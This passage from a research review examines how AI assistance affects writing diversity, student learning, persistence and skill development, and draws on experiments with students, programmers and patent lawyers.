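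*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports that suggestions can also narrow differences between cultures. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, the heavy users' essays clustered tightly when plotted by their embeddings, while the control group's were widely scattered. Here too, the heavy users had chosen to use the AI heavily.

Evidence that whole websites have become more uniform since ChatGPT is much weaker. Researchers often measure similarity with the cosine between two texts' embeddings, which is close to 1 when the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. They average it over many pairs of texts and treat a rise as a sign of convergence. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that with some embedding programs this average mostly reflects text length.

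Researchers shortened 20,000 Reddit comments to their first ten words and, separately, to their first 150. The average cosine similarity was 0.904 for the ten-word versions and 0.968 for the 150-word versions, even though both came from the same comments. That difference was eight times as large as the supposed rise in similarity among conservative Reddit users after ChatGPT's release that Liu had reported earlier.

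Liu and Shu then replaced every comment in that study with a random one of about the same length, regardless of topic, author or date. The random comments reproduced 81 per cent of the gap Liu had found between conservatives and liberals. The same test on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, fully reproduced an apparent convergence of answers on technical topics after ChatGPT's release.

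These results don't overturn the experiments. Random assignment protects a comparison from changes over time, and Liu and Shu treat the narrowing that Doshi and Hauser found as genuine. They also show that one common correction to the cosine can wrongly reverse that finding. But an experiment's comparison can still be wrong if people with AI write longer texts than people without it.

Other findings suggest that texts can become more similar in style without becoming more similar in content. In about 880,000 texts, Sourati and colleagues found that AI made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* Contractor and Reyes found no sign that access to AI made their students' essays more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) adds that researchers have mostly measured words and ideas and neglected structure,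 such as how deeply an essay develops its argument.

The task probably explains some of the disagreement. Students who read the same material about gene editing and then explain it will cover many of the same points with or without AI, so their explanations have little variety for AI to reduce. A short story can be about almost anything, so when AI offers many writers the same idea, it can replace many different ideas they would have had themselves.

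The effect also depends on which part of the work the AI does. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) treats homogenisation as depending on where in the process the human contributes. The evidence on which division of labour avoids it is mixed. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, people who used the chatbot for information or advice wrote essays about as varied as those of people without it. But Doshi and Hauser's writers received only ideas from the AI, and their stories still became more alike.

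## Do students learn less when AI helps with an essay?

Contractor and Reyes, whose records of students' chats appeared earlier, provide the most direct evidence. After 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had studied their topic and written their essays, the researchers tested them all without AI, first straight afterwards and again about a week later. This let them measure what the students had learned as well as the essays they handed in.

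Students were randomly assigned both a topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and whether they could use AI. All of them could search the web and received an introductory text that takes about five minutes to read. Correct answers and good essays earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes, so students had a reason to learn the material too.

At the start, students answered about 30 per cent of multiple-choice questions on their topic correctly. After the study period, those without AI got 56.3 per cent right, and those with access to it scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). On a second, unannounced test, those without AI averaged 50.0 per cent, and those who had had access scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 SD). The first of these two tests had five questions and the second had ten, so both differences were less than half a question.

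The later result is less certain. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.068), just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to a gain of about 8 points.

The essays showed a similar pattern. An AI model and people with postgraduate degrees marked them without being told which students had had access to AI. The AI group's first essays scored 0.34 SD higher than the other group's, but AI had written part of them. A detector classed 6.6 per cent of the other group's text as AI-generated, and the share was 22 percentage points higher in the AI group. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Reyes and Contractor had reported that essay quality changed little while students had access to AI, so the figure for the first essay seems to depend on details of the marking or analysis.

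A week later, everyone wrote a second essay on the same topic without help. Those who had AI help with the first essay wrote better second essays, by 0.24 SD (p = 0.083), and improved most in their use of evidence and examples. First essays on the same question were about as similar to each other with AI as without it. Their average cosine similarity was 0.788 without AI and 0.003 higher with it. The two groups' essays were about the same length, so the text-length distortion that Liu and Shu found elsewhere is unlikely to be hiding a difference in similarity.

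Students misjudged these effects. Those with AI learned slightly more but did not rate their knowledge any higher. Those without it guessed that AI would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect.

### From access to use

The gain of 7.2 points is the average effect of being allowed to use AI across the whole group, including the roughly three in ten students who never used it. If 100 students have access and their average rises by 7.2 points, they gain 720 points in total. If access does nothing for the 30 who don't use AI, the other 70 gain all 720, or about 10.3 points each. The exact calculation by Contractor and Reyes gives 10.4 points per user on the first test and 5.5 a week later.

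Comparing users with non-users would give a distorted result because students chose for themselves whether to use AI. Those who had access but didn't use it had an average SAT score of 1434, well above the average of any group of AI users. Dividing the effect of access by the share of users avoids this problem because access was randomly assigned. The 7.2-point effect of access is still the relevant figure for a college deciding whether to allow AI, since it can permit AI but can't make every student use it.

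Some of the first gain probably came from cheating. During the first test, supervisors caught more rule-breaking among students with AI access (by 5.6 percentage points), and more of these students later admitted to using unauthorised help (by 9.6 points). Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the effect. When they leave out the students who admitted to cheating, the gain falls from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Supervisors saw no violations in the second session and no student reported one, so the smaller gain a week later is better evidence of learning.

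### Why AI can raise or lower learning

Both groups worked for nearly 33 minutes on average. Students with AI access spent about 5 percentage points less of their time writing and about 4 points more reading and searching, and they enjoyed the task slightly more. The shift away from writing is less than two minutes, so it can't explain much of the gain. Still, if students learned mainly by writing, the AI group should have learned slightly less, but it didn't.

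To explain how AI could help some students and harm others, Contractor and Reyes built a mathematical model. In it, a student puts effort *r* into research (reading and searching) and effort *w* into writing. Both kinds of effort add to the student's knowledge, K. The quality of the essay, Q, depends on the writing and on what the student knows. In slightly simpler notation than theirs:

K = ar + bw

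Q = w + cK

Here *a* and *b* are how much the student learns from each unit of research and writing, and *c* is how much of the student's knowledge shows in the essay. The student values each unit of knowledge at *v* and each unit of essay quality at *g*, for example because of the grade. Each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last. The student therefore chooses *r* and *w* to make the following as large as possible, where a higher μ means that effort is less tiring:

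vK + gQ − (r² + w²)/2μ

Without AI, the best choices are:

r = μ(v + gc)a

w = μ[(v + gc)b + g]

The total value of a unit of knowledge to the student is *v* + *gc*, where *v* is its value for its own sake and *gc* is its value for improving the essay. Writing has an additional value of *g* because it also improves the essay directly.

An AI tutor raises *a* to a + t, since a student who can ask for explanations learns more from each unit of reading. The student then also reads more, because the effort pays off better. If AI writes the essay, however, the student's own effort no longer affects the grade, and every term containing *g* disappears:

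r = μv(a + t)

w = μvb

A student who cares only about the grade (v = 0) now makes no effort and learns nothing. Before AI, the same student had to learn something to write a good essay.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Every quantity is 1 except *t*, which is 0.5, so each unit of reading is 50% more productive with the tutor.

| Situation | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
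|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI explains, student writes | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| AI explains and writes the essay | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

The student who delegates the essay has the same tutor as the student in the second row but learns less than the student with no AI. With these numbers, the delegating student would match the student with no AI only if the tutor doubled what a student learns from each unit of reading.

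In the model, a student who values knowledge might still delegate because the effort saved can be worth more than the knowledge lost. In the second row, the student's own essay would have a quality of 10.5. Delegating saves effort worth about 7.4 and gives up knowledge worth 4.25, so the student would accept an AI essay about 3.1 points worse than their own. A student with less interest in the topic, or with another deadline that evening, would accept an even worse one.

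The model assumes that AI explanations make reading more productive and that students learn by writing, so it is not evidence that any of this happens. Because AI can raise or lower average learning in the model, the average gain at Middlebury is consistent with it but doesn't test it. A better test would compare students who delegated work to AI with students who used it for explanations. The model predicts that the students who delegated will have an advantage on the first essay but lose it when they write unaided, while those who used AI for explanations will keep what they learned.

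### What happened to the students who delegated

The table shows how many standard deviations each group of AI users averaged above or below the students without AI. A research assistant sorted the users into groups by reading their chats.

| Use of AI | Students | First test | First essay (with AI) | Test a week later | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI worked with the student | 46 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
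| Both | 20 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| AI did the work | 7 | 0.29 | 1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The delegating students wrote by far the best essays while they had AI. A week later, their essays were slightly worse than those of students who had never had it, though that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.54). The delegating students' fall over that week (1.64 SD) is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.023), and the model predicts it.

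This group had only seven students, and they chose to delegate. They started with more knowledge than the students who asked for explanations, getting 43 per cent of the first questions right compared with 27 per cent, and may have seen less reason to study. The sorting is also uncertain, because Claude put 18 students in the delegating group when Contractor and Reyes had it sort the same chats. The results by type of use therefore can't show what delegation does to students in general.

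The 20 students who did both had the highest scores on the first test, even though the detector classed 57 per cent of their text as AI-generated. Perhaps having AI write part of an essay does little harm to students who also ask it questions, or perhaps these students were just keen. The model can't distinguish between these explanations because it treats delegation as all or nothing.

### What other experiments found

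The Middlebury students could not save time by delegating to AI because those who finished early had to stay and wait, unlike most students working at home. Middlebury is also a selective college. The students in the experiment had an average SAT score of 1386, and more than 80 per cent of the college's undergraduates were already using AI. A stronger model than GPT-4o might explain the topic better, which could increase learning, but it would also write an essay that students were more tempted to use, which could reduce it.

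The gain was not unusual, however. Contractor and Reyes collected 14 other randomised experiments that compared the unaided test scores of students who had worked with and without AI. AI raised scores by an average of 0.19 SD (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), excluding their own result.

The interval describes uncertainty about the average, but individual results varied much more, from a loss of 0.19 SD to a gain of 0.86 SD. Most of the experiments were about medicine, programming, mathematics or languages, and some used AI in ways that few students would on their own. In Nigeria, for example, teachers guided the AI sessions. The task closest to an essay was a radiation biology assignment that dental students in Cyprus completed with either ChatGPT or an ordinary literature search. The ChatGPT group scored 0.52 SD higher on a surprise exam, but only 70 students took it.

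Franco and colleagues gave some students at the University of Nottingham unrestricted access to ChatGPT while they studied Esperanto. Access made almost no difference to scores on average (0.04 SD). Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions, and those who copied and pasted heavily scored below the average of the group without AI.

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a separate review of randomised trials, found a larger average gain in knowledge, 0.53 SD, across 12 trials of personal learning aids that used language models. The review rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. It also calculated that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a loss of 0.81 SD to a gain of 1.88 SD, so the average gain is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular course.

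### Studies that found losses

A randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) found a loss larger than the Middlebury gain. According to *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026), a blog post that corrects exaggerated claims about the trial, business undergraduates in Brazil took a course on AI with or without unrestricted use of ChatGPT. In a test 45 days later, those who had used ChatGPT scored 11 percentage points (0.68 SD) lower. The post accepts the result but warns that it may not extend to other students, subjects or ways of using AI.

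Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from chatbots with learning from web searches. Their paper covers seven experiments with 10,462 people, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Participants researched a topic with either a chatbot or a search engine, then wrote advice about it for someone else. Melumad reports in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that those who used a chatbot felt they had learned less and put less effort into the advice. Their advice was shorter, more generic and less factual.

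In one of the experiments, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the advice from language-model users less helpful and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

Melumad and Yun think people who search the web learn more deeply because they have to find sources and fit them together, whereas a chatbot does this for its users. Consistent with this, the difference appeared even when both groups saw the same core facts. But the advice may also reflect how hard people tried. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. At Middlebury, by contrast, good answers and essays improved a student's chances of winning money.

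By far the largest reported losses come from a study of ordinary schools. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China for 30 months. In June 2025, they asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI. They then compared how each user's marks changed after the month of first use with how the marks of pupils who never used AI changed over the same period.

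After six months of AI use, pupils' homework marks had risen by 18 per cent, and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. But their marks in monthly exams, taken without AI or notes, had fallen by 20 per cent. Marks in the high-school and college entrance exams fell more slowly, but pupils who had used AI for at least two years saw a similar drop to the one in monthly exams.

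The 20 per cent fall in monthly exam marks equals 1.4 SD, which is very large for education research. The figure is so large partly because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects. These averages vary less between pupils than marks in a single subject, so the same fall equals more SDs. In mathematics alone, marks fell by 22 per cent, or 0.84 SD, which is still much larger than any loss in the 14 experiments.

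Pupils chose whether and when to start using AI, so something else might have caused their marks to fall. For example, a pupil who was losing interest in school might have started using AI to finish homework quickly. However, users and non-users had almost the same marks until the users started, and only five pupils not using AI ever saw their marks fall by more than 20 per cent in six months. Marks also fell more for heavier users, by 5 per cent for those who used AI for up to an hour a week and by 30 per cent for those who used it for five hours or more.

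These checks make it likely that AI use caused much of the fall, but the exact size of the effect is less certain. Pupils recalled their starting dates or looked them up in their apps, sometimes more than two years later. The losses also varied by subject, from 9 per cent in Chinese to an average of 27 per cent in social sciences such as politics and geography, and the homework was not mainly essays.

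An earlier observational study, *Generative AI Usage and Exam Performance* (2024), also found that students who used generative AI did worse in exams.

### Why the results disagree

Differences in how long students worked probably explain much of the disagreement. At Middlebury, students with and without AI worked equally long, whereas the Chinese pupils cut their homework time by about 30 per cent. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline among American college students doing mathematics problems online. After ChatGPT's release, the time they spent learning from problems that AI can easily solve fell by 2.8 per cent a quarter, or 26.9 per cent over eleven quarters. Supervised students showed no such decline, so better teaching or software is unlikely to explain it.

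A rough calculation shows how a shorter session could cancel the benefit of AI. On the later test, the Middlebury students without AI scored about 19 points higher than at the start. Using AI added 5.5 points to that gain, or about 28 per cent. If AI users had also worked for 30 per cent less time, and had learned in proportion to that time, they would have learned 1.28 × 0.70 ≈ 0.90 times as much as students without AI, a loss of 10 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the tests had different questions and learning is rarely proportional to time. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result does not mean widespread AI use will increase learning.

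Lost study time can't explain the whole fall in China, though. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that pupils saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week on homework, only 5 to 6 per cent of their total study time, including lessons. They suggest that homework teaches more per hour than most studying because pupils have to recall and apply what they know. A pupil who skips this practice may also follow the next lesson less well. Pupils who delegate their weekend homework probably delegate other schoolwork too.

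The effect also depends on how students use AI. After more than five months of use, 81 per cent of the Chinese AI users were finishing homework in under 50 minutes, faster than any pupil without AI. They got high homework marks but very low exam marks, as one would expect if AI were doing the work for them. AI users who still spent as long on homework as pupils without AI did about as well as those pupils in exams. They had not been better students beforehand, but their parents may have watched them more closely, so making other pupils spend longer on homework might not have the same effect.

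A randomized experiment by Bastani and colleagues gives firmer evidence that the type of use matters. Among Turkish pupils, an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot lowered marks on a mathematics exam taken without AI, while a version that withheld answers left marks almost unchanged.

Researchers also compared AI with different alternatives. Melumad and Yun had people use a chatbot instead of a search engine. The Middlebury students could use both and had an introductory text to read. A chatbot may help when it adds explanations to a student's reading, even if it does not help when it replaces the reading. Yan and colleagues describe an experiment in which students researched a scientific controversy with either ChatGPT or a search engine. Those who used ChatGPT found the work less demanding but reasoned less well about the issue afterwards.

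Some of the differences may come from the tests. Multiple-choice questions can show that students remember facts without revealing that they have only a shallow understanding of how the facts fit together. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Middlebury students with earlier access to AI also wrote better essays without it, and those essays required them to connect ideas and support an argument.

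Students' reports of how engaged they felt are not a reliable measure of how much they learned. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more cognitive engagement than those who studied in traditional ways, but did worse on the test.

Barcaui's result is the hardest to reconcile with the gains at Middlebury, since both experiments randomly assigned students to use ChatGPT or not and later tested them without it. But Barcaui tested students after 45 days, while Contractor and Reyes tested them after only seven. By the seventh day, the Middlebury gain had shrunk from 7.2 to 3.9 points, though that drop could be due to chance, and nobody tested whether any of the gain remained five weeks later.

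## Do people write and reason worse once the AI is taken away?

The Middlebury students wrote their second essays on the topic they had already studied, so a better essay may only mean that they knew more about gene editing or blockchain. Skills, unlike knowledge of a topic, can be used on subjects a person has never studied. Someone who has learned to cut a rambling letter down to its main point can do it with any letter. Habits also carry over, so a student who gives up as soon as a problem looks hard will probably do so in more than one subject.

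### Practising with AI, then writing without it

Few researchers have tested writing skill directly. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) say they know of only one earlier experiment that controlled who could use AI for a writing task, the MIT study. Its fourth session was too small to measure a skill, so Lira and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 7,000 people in total.

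In the first experiment, 2,238 people had two minutes to improve a badly written cover letter. They then read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". The researchers randomly assigned them to practise on a new letter with an AI tool, practise without AI or skip practice. The tool instantly rewrote the whole letter according to the five principles, and people could edit the result. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to improve another letter without AI, on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

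People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 SD. In another test a day later, the gap was 0.41 SD. The AI group had also worked less hard, typing about a quarter as much as the others during practice. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, nearly two thirds expected practising alone to work better.

Lira and colleagues think people learned from the AI's example. To test this, they had some of the 2,003 people in a later experiment just look at the AI's version of the practice letter, without editing it. These people spent about three minutes less than those who practised alone, but scored 0.37 SD higher on the unaided test and did as well as people who had used the tool. A rewritten letter shows writers how much to cut, which they would have to guess if they had only read the advice "less is more".

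This result counts against the idea that directive use always teaches people less, because the AI reworded everything and people learned by reading its version. It is weaker evidence for the value of AI in particular. Everyone practised on letters that the researchers supplied, so a printed model answer might have worked just as well.

The comparison also makes the tool look more effective, because people who had practised alone scored only 0.05 SD higher a day later than people who had not practised at all. GPT-4o marked the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool applied, so letters that resembled the tool's output would score well. Its marks agreed with human markers' nearly as closely as the human markers agreed with each other. But the AI group's advantage was small when other people read pairs of letters and chose whom to interview. They picked letters from the AI group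 54 per cent of the time and letters from people who had practised alone 50 per cent of the time.

Another experiment compared the tool with professional editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience. After writing a letter alone, 2,997 people revised it the next day using the AI tool, an editor's comments and rewritten version, or Google. When they wrote a new letter without help, the AI group scored 0.20 SD higher than the editors' group and 0.46 SD higher than the Google group. But readers were equally willing to interview people from the AI and editor groups, so the safest conclusion is that the tool taught this task about as well as an editor did.

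Improving a supplied letter leaves out deciding what to say, a hard part of writing an essay. Each person also used the tool only once, and Lira and colleagues leave open whether repeated use would bring smaller gains or even losses.

There is little evidence from other kinds of writing. In the second essays that Contractor and Reyes collected, style and clarity were among the areas where students with earlier AI access gained most. That could reflect better writing skill, but the overall gain was uncertain. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved short pieces such as Facebook posts and welcome emails, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks that people did alone. Those writers apparently learned little from the AI, but this does not show that their writing got worse.

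### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people keep trying after they lose an AI assistant. They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who reviewed writing assistants and the Liu and colleagues who published a paper on AI tutoring in university courses in October 2026.

The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans for three experiments, each lasting about 13 to 15 minutes. In the first two, people solved problems with fractions, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Those in the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solution to each problem, so they only had to type "answer?" to get it. After 11 or 12 problems, the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more to solve alone. The third experiment used reading questions from SAT practice material, five before the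 AI was removed and three after.

People could skip any problem, and wrong or skipped answers didn't affect their pay. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
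| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could solve three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26 per cent of the comparison group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, so more of the weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The drop in problems solved shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

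In the reading experiment, both differences were 0.42 SD. This experiment is the better evidence that people became less persistent, though each person was given only three questions. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as skipped, because nobody could have read the text in that time.

After the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27 per cent said they had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12 per cent said they had not used the AI. People who asked for hints later solved 76 per cent of the problems, compared with 65 per cent for those who asked for answers (a difference of 0.30 SD). They also skipped fewer problems, 5 per cent compared with 13 per cent (0.31 SD).

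People chose how to use the AI, so the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers doesn't show that asking for hints protects people. The 37 people who ignored the AI solved 89 per cent of the final problems, while the comparison group, which also practised without AI, solved 77 per cent. Differences in practice can't easily explain that gap, so it must come mostly from who these people were, or from chance. The same could be true of the gap between hints and answers. The three easy problems at the start had shown no significant difference between any of the groups, but they may have been too easy to reveal one.

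The lower scores may also simply be due to missed practice. People without AI had just worked through about a dozen fraction problems, whereas people who asked for answers had missed most of that work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on logic puzzles. Everyone took tests without AI before and after a stage where they could ask it for help. People who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. Once the researchers had accounted for effort and initial ability, how often people asked the AI was unrelated to their improvement.

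A lack of practice doesn't fully explain why people would skip a question they could attempt without penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people are used to instant answers, working unaided starts to feel slow. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not test them separately.

### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

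Programming is a useful comparison because AI can explain, correct or write a whole program, just as it can an essay. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 mostly junior software developers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a set of ready-made tools for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half the developers, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution.

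Developers with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, though this difference could be due to chance. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, a difference of 0.74 SD. According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more.

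The researchers watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted AI users by what they did.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
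| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Developers who asked the AI for explanations or asked it about concepts scored roughly as well as those without AI, or better. Two people had the AI write their code but still learned, by then asking enough questions to understand it. Four others drifted from supportive to directive use within one session. But these groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the scores can't show what would happen if a company told its developers to ask more questions.

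*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, mentioned earlier for its findings on ownership, also tested whether such a gap lasts. Fifty-five computing students had 30 minutes to complete three short programs with either ChatGPT or a web search without AI. The ChatGPT group's programs scored 89 per cent and the search group's 69 per cent. Students then answered ten questions from memory about the tasks and their own code, and the ChatGPT group scored 41 per cent and the search group 53 per cent. When they answered the same questions 48 hours later, the scores were 39 and 52 per cent.

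The two groups therefore forgot at about the same rate, but the ChatGPT group had learned less to begin with. After two days, 12 of its 29 members could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of 26 in the search group.

Time spent could again explain much of this. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* reports that students with ChatGPT worked for an average of 16 minutes, and those without it for 24. About half of the ChatGPT group pasted in the instructions and accepted the solution. One student instead asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give only questions and hints, but the conversation kept repeating itself, and the student ran out of time before reaching the third task.

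The quiz mainly tested what students remembered from one session and did not require them to write a new program without help. The same paper describes an earlier experiment with beginners learning Python, in which AI improved their programs but made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately afterwards or a week later. Using AI to program therefore does not consistently cause this loss, even for beginners.

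### Three years of mathematics problems

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for effects across the student population using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics system. Besides the fall in study time described earlier, they examined whether students did worse in supervised tests on problems that AI can easily solve.

Researchers compared two kinds of maths problem. A student can paste a word problem about mixing two liquids into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but it is much harder to do this with a problem that requires dragging points on an interactive graph. If a new cohort of students is weaker at mathematics generally, results should be worse on both kinds, but if students have stopped practising the problems that AI can do for them, results should fall more on word problems.

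The data came from a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a student may take. The system normally adapts its questions to each student, which would distort the comparison, so the researchers used only the one question in 30 that it picks independently of the student's level. This left 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions between 2020 and 2025. In simplified notation, their model is:

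ln[p/(1 − p)] = d + t + βAn

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, and p/(1 − p) is the *odds*, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. *d* accounts for the difficulty of each question, and *t* for anything that affects all questions in the same quarter. *A* is 1 for a word problem and 0 for a graph problem, and *n* is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release. β measures how much performance on word problems changes each quarter relative to graph problems.

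Rismanchian and colleagues estimated β at −0.026. Over eleven quarters, this multiplies the odds by e^(−0.026 × 11), or about 0.75, which is the reported 25 per cent fall. The number of correct answers would fall by a smaller percentage. If students would otherwise have had a 60 per cent chance of solving a word problem, their odds would fall from 1.5 to about 1.13, and their chance to 53 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 2 per cent to a 44 per cent fall in the odds.

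In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent instead. The researchers argue that only AI can explain both results, because students could use it to answer the unsupervised questions but not the supervised ones. The rise is good evidence that students use AI during unsupervised tests, but it doesn't show why supervised results fell, which could have a different cause.

For example, if students had become worse at reading, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their schooling, they would struggle more with word problems than with graphs. Colleges may also have changed which students they test under supervision. Some of the checks count against such explanations. Before ChatGPT, students had not been getting worse at word problems relative to graph problems, and leaving out the pandemic quarters barely changed the estimate. But students who took the test in 2025 had still gone through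 school during the pandemic.

The records also don't show who used AI, and the students in the study-time data are not the ones who took the placement test, so the researchers can't check whether students who delegated their homework went on to fail. Less practice because of AI is a likely reason for the fall, but this study alone can't establish that. Four authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

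### From minutes to years

Most of these experiments gave people AI for less than an hour. Shen and Tamkin tested people within minutes of removing it, as did Liu and colleagues. The follow-up tests came after one day for the cover letters, two days for the computing students and a week at Middlebury. The results after these longer waits were mixed. People who had used AI still wrote better cover letters, but the computing students who had used it still remembered less.

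People may do worse only briefly after losing a tool. Someone who has driven an automatic car for a month may stall a manual at the first traffic light but drive it normally ten minutes later. Liu and colleagues asked only three questions after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether their participants would have caught up after more questions. To find out whether a decline lasts, researchers would have to keep testing people without AI and see whether the gap closes with practice.

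Learning less is also different from losing a skill. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had never used Trio, so those with AI can't have forgotten it. They learned less about it in half an hour than the developers without AI, and might make up the difference in another half hour. It would matter more if experienced writers lost the ability to build an argument, but none of these experiments tested that.

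Results over months are mixed. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI designed by lecturers for their own classes raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations on assessments that students mostly took on paper under supervision. Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that after three months with an AI drafting assistant, senior patent lawyers did better unaided work than colleagues who had not had it, but junior lawyers on average did not. Yao also describes call-centre workers who kept some of their extra speed when their AI assistant broke down.

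The clearest warning that using AI may weaken an established skill comes from medicine. Before doctors began using AI to help them spot growths during colonoscopies, they found at least one in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. Yao takes these figures from an observational study, so differences between the patients before and after could explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from writing.

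Yao tracked 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, and instead looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among ordinary users, those who showed these signs more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved slightly less. Those whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6 per cent of the average gain.

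Users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear loss. Among recent entrants to one of these contests, those who shifted more towards the pattern even tended to have higher team scores. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds keep out people who let AI replace their practice. However, the pattern did not clearly begin with the release of ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier AI coding assistant, so some of what looks like AI use may be something else.

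## Which writers gain most, and which are most at risk?

On Codeforces, elite programmers showed no clear loss from using AI, while ordinary users improved slightly less with it. A study of patent lawyers offers a firmer comparison of experienced and inexperienced people, because researchers decided who got the AI.

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 lawyers at 11 American firms that draft patents for Google. The researchers randomly gave 90 of them an unreleased Google writing tool for three months, while the other 43 worked without it. The tool could reword a chosen sentence, insert a new one, check a document for inconsistencies or comment on it as an editor might, so lawyers could use it supportively or directively.

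Park (2026) describes the tests in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed Korean summary of the paper. The lawyers drafted part of a patent for an imaginary invention after about 10 days and again after about 90, and those in the AI group could use the tool. In a final test, nobody could use it, and everyone had to correct a patent draft full of errors and comment on its strengths and weaknesses. Some of the errors were single words. For example, if a patent calls a part "essential", a competitor may be able to copy the invention by leaving that part out. Two lawyers from another firm marked each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

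| Test | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (AI group, others) | Advantage of the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, 10 days | AI group | 70, 35 | 0.34 SD |
| Draft, 90 days | AI group | 67, 31 | 0.38 SD |
| Review, 90 days | Nobody | 62, 29 | 0.32 SD |

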